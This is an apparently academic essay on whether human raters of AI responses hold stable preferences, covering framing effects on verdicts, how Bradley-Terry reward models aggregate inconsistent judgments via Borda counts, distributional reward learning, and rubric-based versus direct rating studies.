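The other two pairs are no closer to being equivalent. Both versions in one pair are about finding weaknesses in an app, but the first rules out exploiting them and the second includes a request for detailed steps. The last pair has two harmless but different questions, one about what degrees senior executives at Goldman Sachs usually hold and one about where its chief executive went to college.

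The two app prompts had almost the same average score, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart. The shifts must have gone in both directions and cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at averages would conclude that the wording made no difference.

For the four pairs they considered different, the researchers decided which prompt was more harmful and counted how often people's scores clearly reversed that order. This happened in 31 of 392 pairs of scores, or 7.9%. They interpret these reversals as non-attitudes because they think no coherent set of values could produce them. In some cases that conclusion is hasty. Two of the prompts ask which household items people misuse to injure themselves, but only one adds that the writer wants to understand the risks "to avoid them". Ghafouri and colleagues expected the addition to make the prompt seem safer, but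 one person scored the prompt with it 45 and the prompt without it 0. She may have thought that someone who adds this about herself is more likely to be in danger. "States a wish to avoid harm" and "suggests that the writer is at risk" could both be accurate descriptions of that prompt, but the first makes it seem less harmful and the second makes it seem more harmful.

Even with perfectly matched prompts, this evidence would be indirect, because the person who scored the reactor prompts 100 and 0 had read two texts, whereas our rater reads one text and thinks of it in two ways. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people who scored reworded prompts, and two of them (about 13%) gave supposedly equivalent prompts scores at least 15 points apart. In one item, the researchers kept the response the same and changed the question from how much people liked it to how much they preferred it.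 This changes the criterion but leaves the description of the response unspecified.

### Could it be noise?

Some raters were clearly inattentive, like the one who gave 91 to a reply that only repeated the user's message. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain all the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks and scored clear cases consistently were still inconsistent elsewhere, and the inconsistencies depended on the wording and the type of content. The Goldman Sachs prompts support this argument. Careless clicking should affect all prompts about equally, but only 5% of people scored the two Goldman Sachs prompts more than 30 points apart, against 22% for the app prompts and 24% for the reactor prompts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who think two prompts are harmless will put both near the bottom of the scale, where there is less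 room to differ. Kirk and colleagues had themselves warned that a sliding scale is demanding and makes a person's own scores noisier.

A more technical objection is that better statistical models could absorb the inconsistency, for instance by letting some people or items be noisier than others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but reply that a non-attitude contains no information about what someone values, while a constructed preference contains some if the framing stays the same. This seems right. Suppose a rater prefers A when she is thinking about coverage. A model that treats her verdict as a noisier version of "she prefers A" loses the useful information that her preference was tied to coverage. But to use that information, a developer needs a record of what she was thinking about for each score, which neither dataset has.

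They also reply that the inconsistency leans in one direction. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. The researchers simulated panels of five people, each voting on whether a prompt scored above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

Nobody had scored a prompt twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency differently here. They compared how much a person's scores varied across prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of the prompts they scored. This measure can count good judgment as inconsistency, because someone who gives a mild question about self-harm 10 and a dangerous one 95 may just be telling them apart. Li and colleagues had deliberately included prompts at every level of harm.

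The 18.6% figure is also doubtful. In the simulation, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters therefore seems to have changed about 11% of verdicts. We get close to 18.6% only by adding the two counts together. Some verdicts would have changed whichever raters the researchers removed, because nearly two-thirds of the prompts were meant to be of middling harm, where a panel of five can easily go either way. A fair comparison would remove half the raters at random.

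Someone can have a definite preference and still contradict herself. Suppose a rater's hidden utility for A is higher than for B by 0.2. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she picks A 55% of the time. If she compares them twice, the chance of two different verdicts is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 50%. Ghafouri and colleagues propose that people who agree with themselves only about half the time when choosing between two options are probably giving non-attitudes, but people with slight preferences would also agree with themselves only about half the time.

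The test can also miss verdicts that depend on the description. A rater who always notices first that A lacks a recommendation will choose B every time and look stable, even if a reminder of A's coverage would have changed her mind. Repeating the question can't reveal this, because nothing prompts her to think of A differently.

### Principles, questions and swapped choices

Developers often give raters a list of principles, and these can conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) defines "alignment discretion" as the latitude raters have in deciding which response is better by those principles. It measures this in two public collections of verdicts, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, and concludes that raters have too much discretion and often use it arbitrarily. A rater judging response A by a principle such as "help users consider everything relevant" would look at its coverage, but if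 she judged it by "answer the question", she would look at its missing recommendation. She has to decide which principle takes priority, just as she has to decide which description does. But arbitrary verdicts in a large collection don't tell us whether any one rater would change her mind, because two raters with firm but opposite priorities would also look inconsistent when we combine their verdicts.

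Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately changed what raters attended to. People compared routes in a driving game in which each move costs a point, each coin earns one, and reaching the goal earns 50. One route may have collected more points so far while another has wasted fewer moves on the way to the goal, so two accurate descriptions can favour different routes. When the researchers displayed either each route's points or how far it fell short of the best possible play, people's verdicts closely followed the displayed measure. Changing only the question also moved the verdicts, but the effect was significant only in some settings.

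So an accurate description of one aspect can change people's verdicts when it appears next to the options. It is unclear how far this applies to AI responses. People who see one statistic beside each route may reasonably take it as a hint about what the researchers want them to judge, which is the leakage that Sher and McKenzie described. People scoring routes in a game are also easier to redirect than people with views about good advice.

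Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that verdicts are more like survey answers than observations of stable preferences, and cite a 2026 paper by D'Alonzo and colleagues for the view that designing a rating task is a kind of survey design. They also mention experiments in which people changed their verdicts when they learned that an AI system would be trained on them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. Such a person also has in mind what the system will learn from A.

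Research on choice blindness suggests that we should be careful about relying on raters to tell us which description they judged by. In a typical experiment, someone chooses one of two options, the experimenter secretly swaps it for the other, and the person fails to notice and explains why she chose the option she had rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that people who rate AI responses also fail to detect swapped preferences. A rater who can defend a choice she didn't make could presumably also give a description she didn't use. Missing a swap doesn't prove that she had no preference, though, since she may have had one and forgotten it.

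*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) describes an experiment closer to what we need. People scored how plausible answers to commonsense questions were, with or without GPT-4o's arguments for and against them. Average scores fell in as many as 69% of cases, depending on the question set and the kind of argument. But false or one-sided claims can also persuade people, so a changed score isn't necessarily a response to an accurate description.

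### A direct test

None of these researchers gave the same raters two accurate descriptions of one AI response and compared the verdicts, though such an experiment wouldn't be hard to design.

A test could start with pairs of responses like A and B, with independent judges confirming that both descriptions of A are true and relevant to the criterion. Raters then read A and B in full and answer factual questions, such as whether A makes a recommendation. Without this step, a change of verdict might only mean that a rater had overlooked something, which on Schick's original account is the only way two descriptions could affect her differently. Next, one sentence appears above A, either "This response sets out both sides" or "This response does not answer the question". B has the same accurate sentence above it every time. Raters choose A or B, say that the two are equally good, or say that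 they can't rank them.

A week or two later, the raters judge the same pair again among many others. Half see the same sentence above A as before, and half see the other one. Suppose 12% of the first group and 30% of the second change their verdict. The 12% is an estimate of ordinary noise, and the remaining 18 percentage points are the effect of the description. The direction of the changes is a further check. Noise should move verdicts towards A about as often as towards B, whereas the description should move them towards A when the sentence mentions coverage and towards B when it mentions the missing answer.

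Raters might still treat the sentence as a hint. The researchers could prevent this by drawing the sentence at random while the raters watch. A few comparisons should also use an accurate but irrelevant sentence, such as "This response contains a semicolon". If verdicts change just as often with that sentence, the content of the description isn't causing the changes. Other comparisons should use two sentences that state the same fact, such as "recommends neither leaving nor staying" and "contains no recommendation to leave or to stay", to separate the effect of different words from that of different facts.

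Varying the user's request would also help. If she has to reply to the start-up by noon, raters should favour B whichever sentence they see. Raters who still switch are probably following the sentence without thinking about the user.

In the last round, raters see both sentences above A, in one order on one day and in the reverse order on another. If those who switched earlier now give the same verdict in both orders, they probably have an overall preference, and each earlier verdict reflected the one feature they had been told about. If their verdicts depend on which sentence comes first, they probably have no settled way of weighing the two features.

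## What does a reward model learn from verdicts that depend on the description?

Without a record of what raters were thinking about, developers can only pool the verdicts and fit one reward to each response. If raters sometimes judged A as a survey and sometimes as a failure to answer, A's single reward has to summarize both sets of verdicts.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects verdicts but isn't an input to the reward model. Its examples include the rater's identity, the criterion she used and the day of the week. The description she had in mind also fits the definition, though it isn't one of the paper's examples.

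### Averaging over descriptions

Suppose that, under any one description, verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Across all the verdicts, the chance that a rater chooses A over B is then an average:

P(A chosen over B) = Σ p(d) / (1 + e^−(r_d(A) − r_d(B)))

Here p(d) is how often raters adopt description d, r_d(A) is A's reward under that description, and Σ is the sum over all the descriptions.

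In general, no single set of rewards reproduces these averages. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds of A beating B are e^(r(A) − r(B)), where odds of 3 to 1 mean that A wins 75% of the time. The odds of A beating B, multiplied by the odds of B beating C, must therefore equal the odds of A beating C. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that one reward per response can reproduce the verdicts exactly if and only if each response can be given a positive number so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of the two responses' numbers.

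Under the Bradley-Terry model, a single set of rewards usually can't match preference rates that are averaged over several descriptions. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 when raters think of A as setting out both sides, and 0, 2 and 1 when they think of it as not answering the question. If each description occurs to them half the time, A beats B in 42.5% of comparisons, B beats C in 73.1%, and A beats C in 57.5%. To match the first two rates, A's reward has to be 0.3 below B's, and B's has to be 1 above C's. A's reward is then 0.7 above C's, which predicts that A beats C in 66.8% of comparisons instead of 57.5%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for a population made up of different types of user.

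The mismatch can appear only with three or more responses. With just A and B, a reward model can match any preference rate except 0% and 100% by adjusting the difference in reward, so a developer would see a perfect fit even if every rater switched between descriptions.

### How B can rank first when A wins more often

When no rewards fit the verdicts exactly, training still produces some. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these rewards rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rate of winning against the alternatives. Their theorem assumes that developers compare every pair equally often, have unlimited verdicts, and can give each response any reward. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly. For instance, changing a neural network's reward for one response also changes its rewards for similar ones.

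The proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, a response's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. If they didn't, raising or lowering its reward slightly would improve the fit. Now suppose A has a higher Borda count than B, but its reward is no higher. Then A's predicted chance of beating any third response is no higher than B's, and its predicted chance of beating B is at most 50%. So A's predicted total is no higher than B's. That contradicts A's higher actual total, since predicted and actual totals are equal. The same reasoning shows that a higher reward requires a higher Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow for a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a best fit exists and doesn't change the order.

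The proof does not depend on why A wins or loses, so the theorem applies both to raters who switch descriptions and to raters who disagree with one another.

To apply it to the job example, suppose raters rank the responses A, B, C when they have "sets out both sides" in mind, and B, C, A when they have "does not answer the question" in mind. If there is no random error and p is the probability that a rater has the first description in mind, then A beats each of B and C with probability p, and B always beats C. Each response's win rates add up to 2p for A, 2 − p for B and 1 − p for C.

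If p is 0.55, the totals are 1.1, 1.45 and 0.45. A wins a majority of its comparisons with each rival, yet B ranks first, because it gains so much from always beating C. A overtakes B only when 2p is greater than 2 − p, which means that p has to exceed 2/3. Setting C's reward at 0, the best-fitting rewards at p = 0.55 are about 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B. They get each response's total right and every separate comparison wrong:

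| Comparison | Raters' verdicts | Prediction from the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Suppose developers add a line to the rating page asking whether each response covers the relevant considerations, and p rises to 0.7. The totals become 1.4 for A and 1.3 for B, so A ranks first. An AI system trained on the new rewards would learn to favour surveys over recommendations, even though no rater had changed her mind about what makes advice good.

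The order also depends on which responses developers compare. If they had left out C, A would have ranked first at p = 0.55. Shirali and colleagues show that the learned order follows a Borda count weighted by how often each response appears. If A and B are equally common in our example, A ranks first at p = 0.55 only if C makes up less than a tenth of the responses. The same result holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on verdicts without a separate reward model.

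Shirali and colleagues estimated how much different groups of people valued each answer to 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each answer would appear in comparisons, without removing any, could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. These are survey answers with estimated rewards, so the percentage may be quite different for AI responses.

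### Is the Borda order the wrong order?

Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the Borda order with the order by utility averaged over the hidden context. The two orders agree if the context adds independent noise to each response's utility, with the same distribution for every response. That condition suits a rater who is equally erratic about every response, but not the job example, where a change of description moves A from first place to last while B and C stay in the same order. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, the option with the highest average utility beats each rival in 60% of comparisons but ranks second in the Borda order.

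No other method could recover the average from comparisons alone. Suppose B is worth 0 and the two descriptions are equally common. If A is worth 3 under one description and −1 under the other, its average is 1. If A is worth 1 and −3 instead, its average is −1. Raters choose A half the time in both cases, so developers can't tell them apart.

But average utility isn't obviously the right target when the hidden variable is a description. The average weights each description by how often it occurs to people, which may depend on page layout. Recall the rater who values A at 2 for its coverage and −1 for not answering, and values B at 0. Suppose she gives the two features equal weight, so that she prefers A. If she thinks of the missing answer nine times in ten and the coverage otherwise, A's average is −0.7, and both the average and the Borda count of her verdicts rank B above A. A reward model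 trained on those verdicts would get her determinate preference wrong.

### One rater who switches, or two who disagree?

Suppose each rater compares A and B once, and 55% choose A. Every rater's preference may change with the description, or 55% may firmly prefer A and the rest B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that anonymous users may provide as little as one comparison each, so developers can't sort the raters into groups to find out which is true.

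Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe exactly what such data leave open. They distinguish lasting disagreement between raters, passing variation within a rater, and cases in which a rater has no strict preference but the form makes her choose. One anonymous forced choice per rater reveals only the overall lean towards A or B. Repeated verdicts from the same people reveal more, as these three explanations of the 55% show:

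| Explanation | Chance that two raters disagree | Chance that one rater contradicts herself |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater switches, choosing A 55% of the time | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 55% always choose A and 45% always choose B | 49.5% | 0% |
| 10% always choose A and 90% have no preference and guess | 49.5% | 45% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two chances measures lasting disagreement. The proof assumes that a rater's repeated verdicts are independent, given what kind of rater she is. A rater who remembers choosing A last week may choose it again just to be consistent, which would make her preference look firmer than it is.

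Even good repeated data don't show whether a rater who contradicts herself switched descriptions, clicked carelessly or had no preference. Saravanan and colleagues add an option to abstain, which measures how many raters have no strict preference. In simulations, combining repeats with abstentions recovers all three of their quantities. But a rater who switches descriptions might never abstain, since she has a clear favourite every time. Her reversals would then count as passing variation, which their decision rule treats as noise to remove. To tell her apart from a careless rater, developers have to vary the description or record it.

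An example in *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026), an economics paper, resembles the switching rater. It models people who can't rank all their options and pick whichever acceptable one is most salient at the moment. An analyst who starts with a list of possible types needs choices from only three occasions to recover how common each type is and how its choices vary, except in special cases. To apply this to AI responses, someone would first have to list the possible types of rater.

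Repeated verdicts are also scarce. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) note that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. They prove that the number of repeats of a comparison needed per person to rank models by average utility grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two models' averages. Halving the gap therefore adds only a fixed number of repeats. A simpler method they consider needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats, so halving the gap quadruples that minimum.

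However, their result assumes that a person's utilities stay fixed while she repeats a comparison. Suppose the rater who values A at 2 or −1 switches description at random between repeats. The difference between her utilities for A and B averages 0.5, but she chooses A 57.5% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a difference of 0.3. More repeats would make developers more confident in the 0.3 without bringing it closer to 0.5.

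### Giving a response more than one number

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a probability distribution over possible rewards. This fits the job example exactly if B's reward is 2, C's is 1, and A's is 3 with probability 0.55 and 0 with probability 0.45. A then beats each of the others 55% of the time, and B always beats C. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the difference between two rewards always has the same logistic spread. This restriction makes the model less flexible.

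A developer who sees A's wide distribution can tell that something is missing from the data, but not whether the spread comes from different raters or different descriptions. The comparisons also don't determine A's average reward, because its higher reward could be 30 instead of 3 without changing any win rate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Since a model could often infer the criterion from the request, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then evaluated the trained models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. An ordinary reward model ranked the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. A distributional model did so in 32.1% of pairs when it ranked responses by their average reward,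 but in only 13.4% when it used a value near the bottom of each response's reward distribution. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

So the improvement came from caution, which makes sense when one of the descriptions is "helps someone commit a crime". The same rule would work poorly for career advice. A's reward under its least favourable description is 0, so the rule would rank A below C, the single word "Stay."

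Another approach keeps one reward per response but changes how far apart training pushes the rewards. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked the language model Llama 3 to judge each pair of responses ten times. They required a bigger gap in reward, called a margin, when the ten judgments agreed, and no extra gap when they split evenly. To test this, they had three people estimate how ten others would divide over each of 150 pairs. The correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the 106 pairs where several answers could be correct, and stayed at 0.80 for the other 44.

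This is a modest gain, and margins don't solve the problem with averages, because each response still has only one reward. They also depend on Llama 3 responding to the features people notice. If it treats A as a survey all ten times, a contested pair will look unanimous. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that fits a scale to represent uncertainty. It doesn't assume that this scale measures raters' noise, since disagreement may come from unclear tasks or legitimate differences. It also shows that variation in response length can affect the scale even when the strength of preference is the same.

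Developers could also record ties, although *TODO* (2024) points out that the standard DPO formula can't use them. More detailed verdicts don't always help. *When Less Is More* (2025) reports simulations in which reducing graded comparisons to a choice of winner made the true ranking easier to recover. But the responses in those simulations had a true ranking, and A and B may not have one.

The most direct remedy is to ask about each feature separately and train a score for each. In the HH-RLHF experiment, a model trained only on helpfulness verdicts judged helpfulness correctly 72.6% of the time but preferred the harmful response to 52.4% of jailbreaks. A model trained only on harmlessness verdicts preferred the harmful response to just 3.7% of jailbreaks, but its 49.5% accuracy on helpfulness was no better than guessing. Either score would be of little use alone, so developers still have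 to decide how to combine them. For response A, they must decide how much weight to give its coverage relative to its missing answer.

Some methods make that choice without anyone noticing. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, and collected verdicts on each pair until all three types agreed. Training on the agreed verdicts raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting the users' average ranking from 89.6% to 93.9%. We could do the same with descriptions by having a rater judge A and B repeatedly under each one and keeping only the rounds in which her verdicts match. For the rater who values A at 2 for coverage and −1 for its answer, the matching verdicts would favour A by odds of e^(2 − 1), or about 2.7 to 1. But this method gives the two descriptions equal weight. If she thinks an answer matters four times as much as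 coverage, her weighted average for A is −0.4 and she prefers B.

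## Can raters settle on a description before they judge?

Once developers have pooled raters' verdicts, they can only guess which description produced each one. They might do better to settle the description before anyone judges. They could try this in at least five ways with response A, which sets out both sides and doesn't answer the question.

### Five procedures and one rater

The developer could specify a description, for example by telling raters to judge A and B as surveys of the considerations. The rater could write her own one-sentence description of each response before choosing between them. She could score coverage and answering separately and have a formula combine the scores. She could also read both descriptions of A together and give one verdict, or give a separate verdict for each description.

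These procedures can produce different results for one person whose preferences never change. Suppose the rater values A at 2 for its coverage and −1 for not answering, and B at 0 on both. If an answer matters three times as much to her as coverage, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A is then worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 to her and B is worth 0, so she prefers B.

| Procedure | Recorded verdict | What determines it |
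|---|---|---|
| The developer stipulates "sets out both sides" | A | The developer's choice of description |
| The rater writes a description first | A or B | What she happens to write |
| She scores each aspect, and a formula weights them equally | A (0.5 against 0) | The weights in the formula |
| She sees both descriptions together | B, if she weighs them as she normally would | Her own weights |
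| She gives one verdict per description | A once and B once | Nothing, until someone combines them |

If all raters with these values follow the stipulation, they will choose A, and they would choose it again next week. Their verdicts therefore agree with each other and stay stable over time, but don't match what the raters care about. Researchers who design tests treat agreement and stability as signs of reliability, whereas validity means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

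If the developer had instead stipulated "does not answer the question", everyone would have chosen B, and agreement would still have been perfect. So she can't use agreement to judge which stipulation was better.

### Telling raters how to judge

Instructions can make people agree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group of 20 said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. A second group of 20 received detailed guidelines and said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group of 20 answered the same question as the second, but received only a short definition.

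On average, two people given the detailed guidelines chose the same label 93.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for people giving their personal view and 72.5% for people given the short definition. People who use one label for most posts will often agree by chance, so researchers usually also report kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 with the detailed guidelines, 0.20 for personal views and 0.15 with the short definition.

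The short definition apparently had no effect, and one line telling raters to "judge this as a survey" might do no better. Detailed guidelines for career advice would have to say, for example, how many considerations count as good coverage and whether mentioning the pension without its value counts as covering it. Even with such guidelines, Röttger and colleagues expect that raters will have to fill some gaps with their own judgment.

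They call the approach with guidelines prescriptive and the one that invites personal views descriptive, and they don't think either is better in general. A company that wants a model to apply its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. They object to leaving the choice open, because the labels then neither apply one view consistently nor record people's different views interpretably. But a kappa of 0.78 is evidence only that people can apply the guidelines consistently, which they could also do with a bad definition of hate speech.

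*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) extended the distinction to data for aligning language models and added a second choice, between broad criteria such as "which output is better?" and specific ones such as honesty. But naming a quality doesn't settle how to judge it. Anthropic's early datasets named helpfulness and harmlessness but mostly let raters decide what the words meant. OpenAI also asked raters about helpfulness for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, but gave them a video and detailed instructions to make the comparisons as unambiguous as possible.

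Some instructions favor one description in cases like the job example. DeepMind told raters of GopherCite, a model that supported its answers with quotations, that "answers which make you read less are better". A rater who applied that line to career advice would have a reason to mark A down for its length and to mark up response C, the single word "Stay." Precise definitions do not always produce agreement either. Researchers at Baidu carefully defined coherence, informativeness, safety and engagingness for a chatbot, but their raters' agreement was still low.

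We can't check whether the hate-speech guidelines brought people closer to the truth, because there was no independent answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a driving game that had one, because they set the rewards themselves. As well as showing a measure next to each route, they trained people to judge by one. Ten people learned to compare routes by points collected, ten by how far each fell short of the best possible play, and ten had no such training. Each person then judged 50 pairs of routes.

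Both trained groups followed their measure significantly more closely than the untrained group. The researchers then fitted rewards to the verdicts and had a simulated driver act on those rewards. Verdicts from people trained on shortfall produced near-perfect driving more often than untrained people's verdicts. But when the researchers trained people to compare points and assumed that they were doing so, the result was worse than with untrained people, even though the trained people followed that measure more closely. The researchers attribute this to a limit on how well comparisons of points can identify the underlying rewards.

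In a second game with different rewards, people trained on points kept using them, but training on shortfall had no significant effect. The researchers suspect the calculations tired people, though untrained people's judgments were already close to those the shortfall measure would give, which left less room for improvement.

Changing only the question was easier but less predictable. With nine people in each group, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved raters slightly but significantly towards judging by points, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the car to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider a path's expected results, but the question significantly moved them towards judging the quality of the decisions. A developer who changes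 the wording therefore has to check which description raters adopted.

### Writing the description first

If raters wrote their own descriptions, they would at least leave the record that was missing from the datasets Ghafouri and colleagues analysed. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a similar record for ordinary labelling, in which people report the guidelines they relied on with each label. Most projects discard this information. With the raters' descriptions, a developer could see that those who chose A mostly wrote about coverage and those who chose B mostly wrote about the missing answer.

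She still couldn't tell whether the description had led to the verdict or the other way round. A rater who already leans towards B may write "doesn't answer the question" because it supports B. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) cites research on legal decisions in which people's view of mixed evidence shifted to fit the conclusion they were forming. It also cites an experiment in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated how likely it was that he had committed the crime. Stating a view of the facts first changed the verdict in that experiment, but it isn't obvious that it improved it.

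The best-known evidence that describing something first can make judgments of it worse comes from a 1991 experiment by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler. Students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only rated the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people focus on whatever reasons are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones that normally determine how much they like something.

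A rater who has to write a sentence about response A could easily give its missing recommendation more weight than she otherwise would. The missing recommendation is easier to put into words than the way A's order and tone would help an anxious person think.

But the jam experiment used experts' ratings as its standard, and students may have different tastes, so a student who moved away from the experts' ratings didn't necessarily move away from their own preference. Advice also differs from jam because reasons are part of what makes advice good. If a rater can't say why A would help someone decide, we may reasonably doubt that it would.

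### Scoring the aspects separately

A rater could report only whether A covers both sides and whether it makes a recommendation, and the developer could work out the verdict from those answers. This looks more objective because each question is narrower than "which response is more helpful?" In their main experiment, Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether people's answers to the narrow questions lead to the same verdicts they would have given directly.

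The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, rules about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal, and was tested on 2,000 images or short texts. For each item, 20 people who hadn't seen the code said only which of the three features it had, and the researchers counted a violation whenever someone reported at least one. Another 20 people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

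People who judged violations directly found fewer than were inferred from the features that others identified. The two methods should have given the same results if judging a violation only meant finding the features. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly for 37.8% of all meals and for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about most.

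A lack of context doesn't seem to explain the gap. An outfit may show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party, so the researchers told a further group what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office or school. The gap remained. In a smaller sample, they also found no significant difference between asking for the verdict before the features and asking for it after. So whether people describe first seems to matter less than whether they know they are deciding if someone broke a rule.

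Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Raters might do something similar with response A. If A ended with the remark that many people in the user's position stay, a rater filling in a checklist could report that A contains no recommendation, while a rater judging helpfulness might consider the hint good enough. A formula applied to the checklist would then lower A's score for an omission that the second rater would have forgiven.

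Balagopalan and colleagues also trained models on both kinds of label and tested how well the models predicted direct judgments. Training on the feature labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. Counting this as a loss assumes that the direct judgments are the right target, and the researchers say it is an open question whether people should establish the facts first or reach a verdict and then justify it. Everyone in their study at least had a code for getting from features to a violation, but developers have no accepted code for how much coverage makes up for a missing recommendation.

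Rubrics are usually longer lists of this kind, and raters can agree very closely on whether an answer meets them. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers checked answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against a list of yes-or-no criteria and agreed on 94.5% of 200 checks, with a kappa of 0.82. The experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instead chose the better of two research reports. Across 5,651 pairs, two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43. We can't attribute the whole difference to the rubric, because exam questions have expected answers. Even among the research reports, experts agreed more about law and regulation than about the arts or daily life, which presumably includes career advice.

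Agreement also varies a lot between items on the same list. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support from AI systems for three qualities, and kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and only 0.40 for "Endorse". Splitting a judgment into parts can reduce agreement. The raters in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) agreed more about students' overall performance than about individual criteria. Agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on only 5 of the 31 criteria for economics tasks and 32 of the 72 for medical tasks. This may be because a rater who is strict about one criterion and lenient about another can still give the same total as a colleague.

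The largest of these datasets comes from HealthBench, a test of how well AI systems answer medical questions, in which physicians judge whether a response meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgments by 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Physicians ticked "met" 77% of the time. If two of them had ticked it at random at that rate, they would have disagreed about 35% of the time, so the criteria and responses clearly guided them, but much disagreement remained.

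Rewriting a few bad criteria would probably not fix this, because knowing which criterion physicians were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular case, so a criterion could be clear for one response and doubtful for another. For example, "Makes a recommendation" is clear for B but not for the version of A that hints at staying. Raters may therefore still have to decide how to describe a response when they apply a single rubric item.

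Missing information had a clearer effect on disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the request was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. These categories explained only about 3% of the variation, but they suggest that telling raters whether the user has a noon deadline could help more than giving them another definition of "helpful". No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't tell whether any of them would have given the same answer again.

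None of this shows whether the criteria were the right ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this question for legal work in *JudgmentBench*. They had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks at three quality levels, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. Then 51 practising lawyers either scored responses against a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better response in each pair. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

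When lawyers compared responses directly, they chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. With the rubric, the higher-level response scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. On about three-quarters of the criteria, responses from different levels got the same points. A rubric for career advice could fail in the same way if it gave a point each for mentioning salary, pension and shares. Two responses could earn every point even if only one explained how to weigh them.

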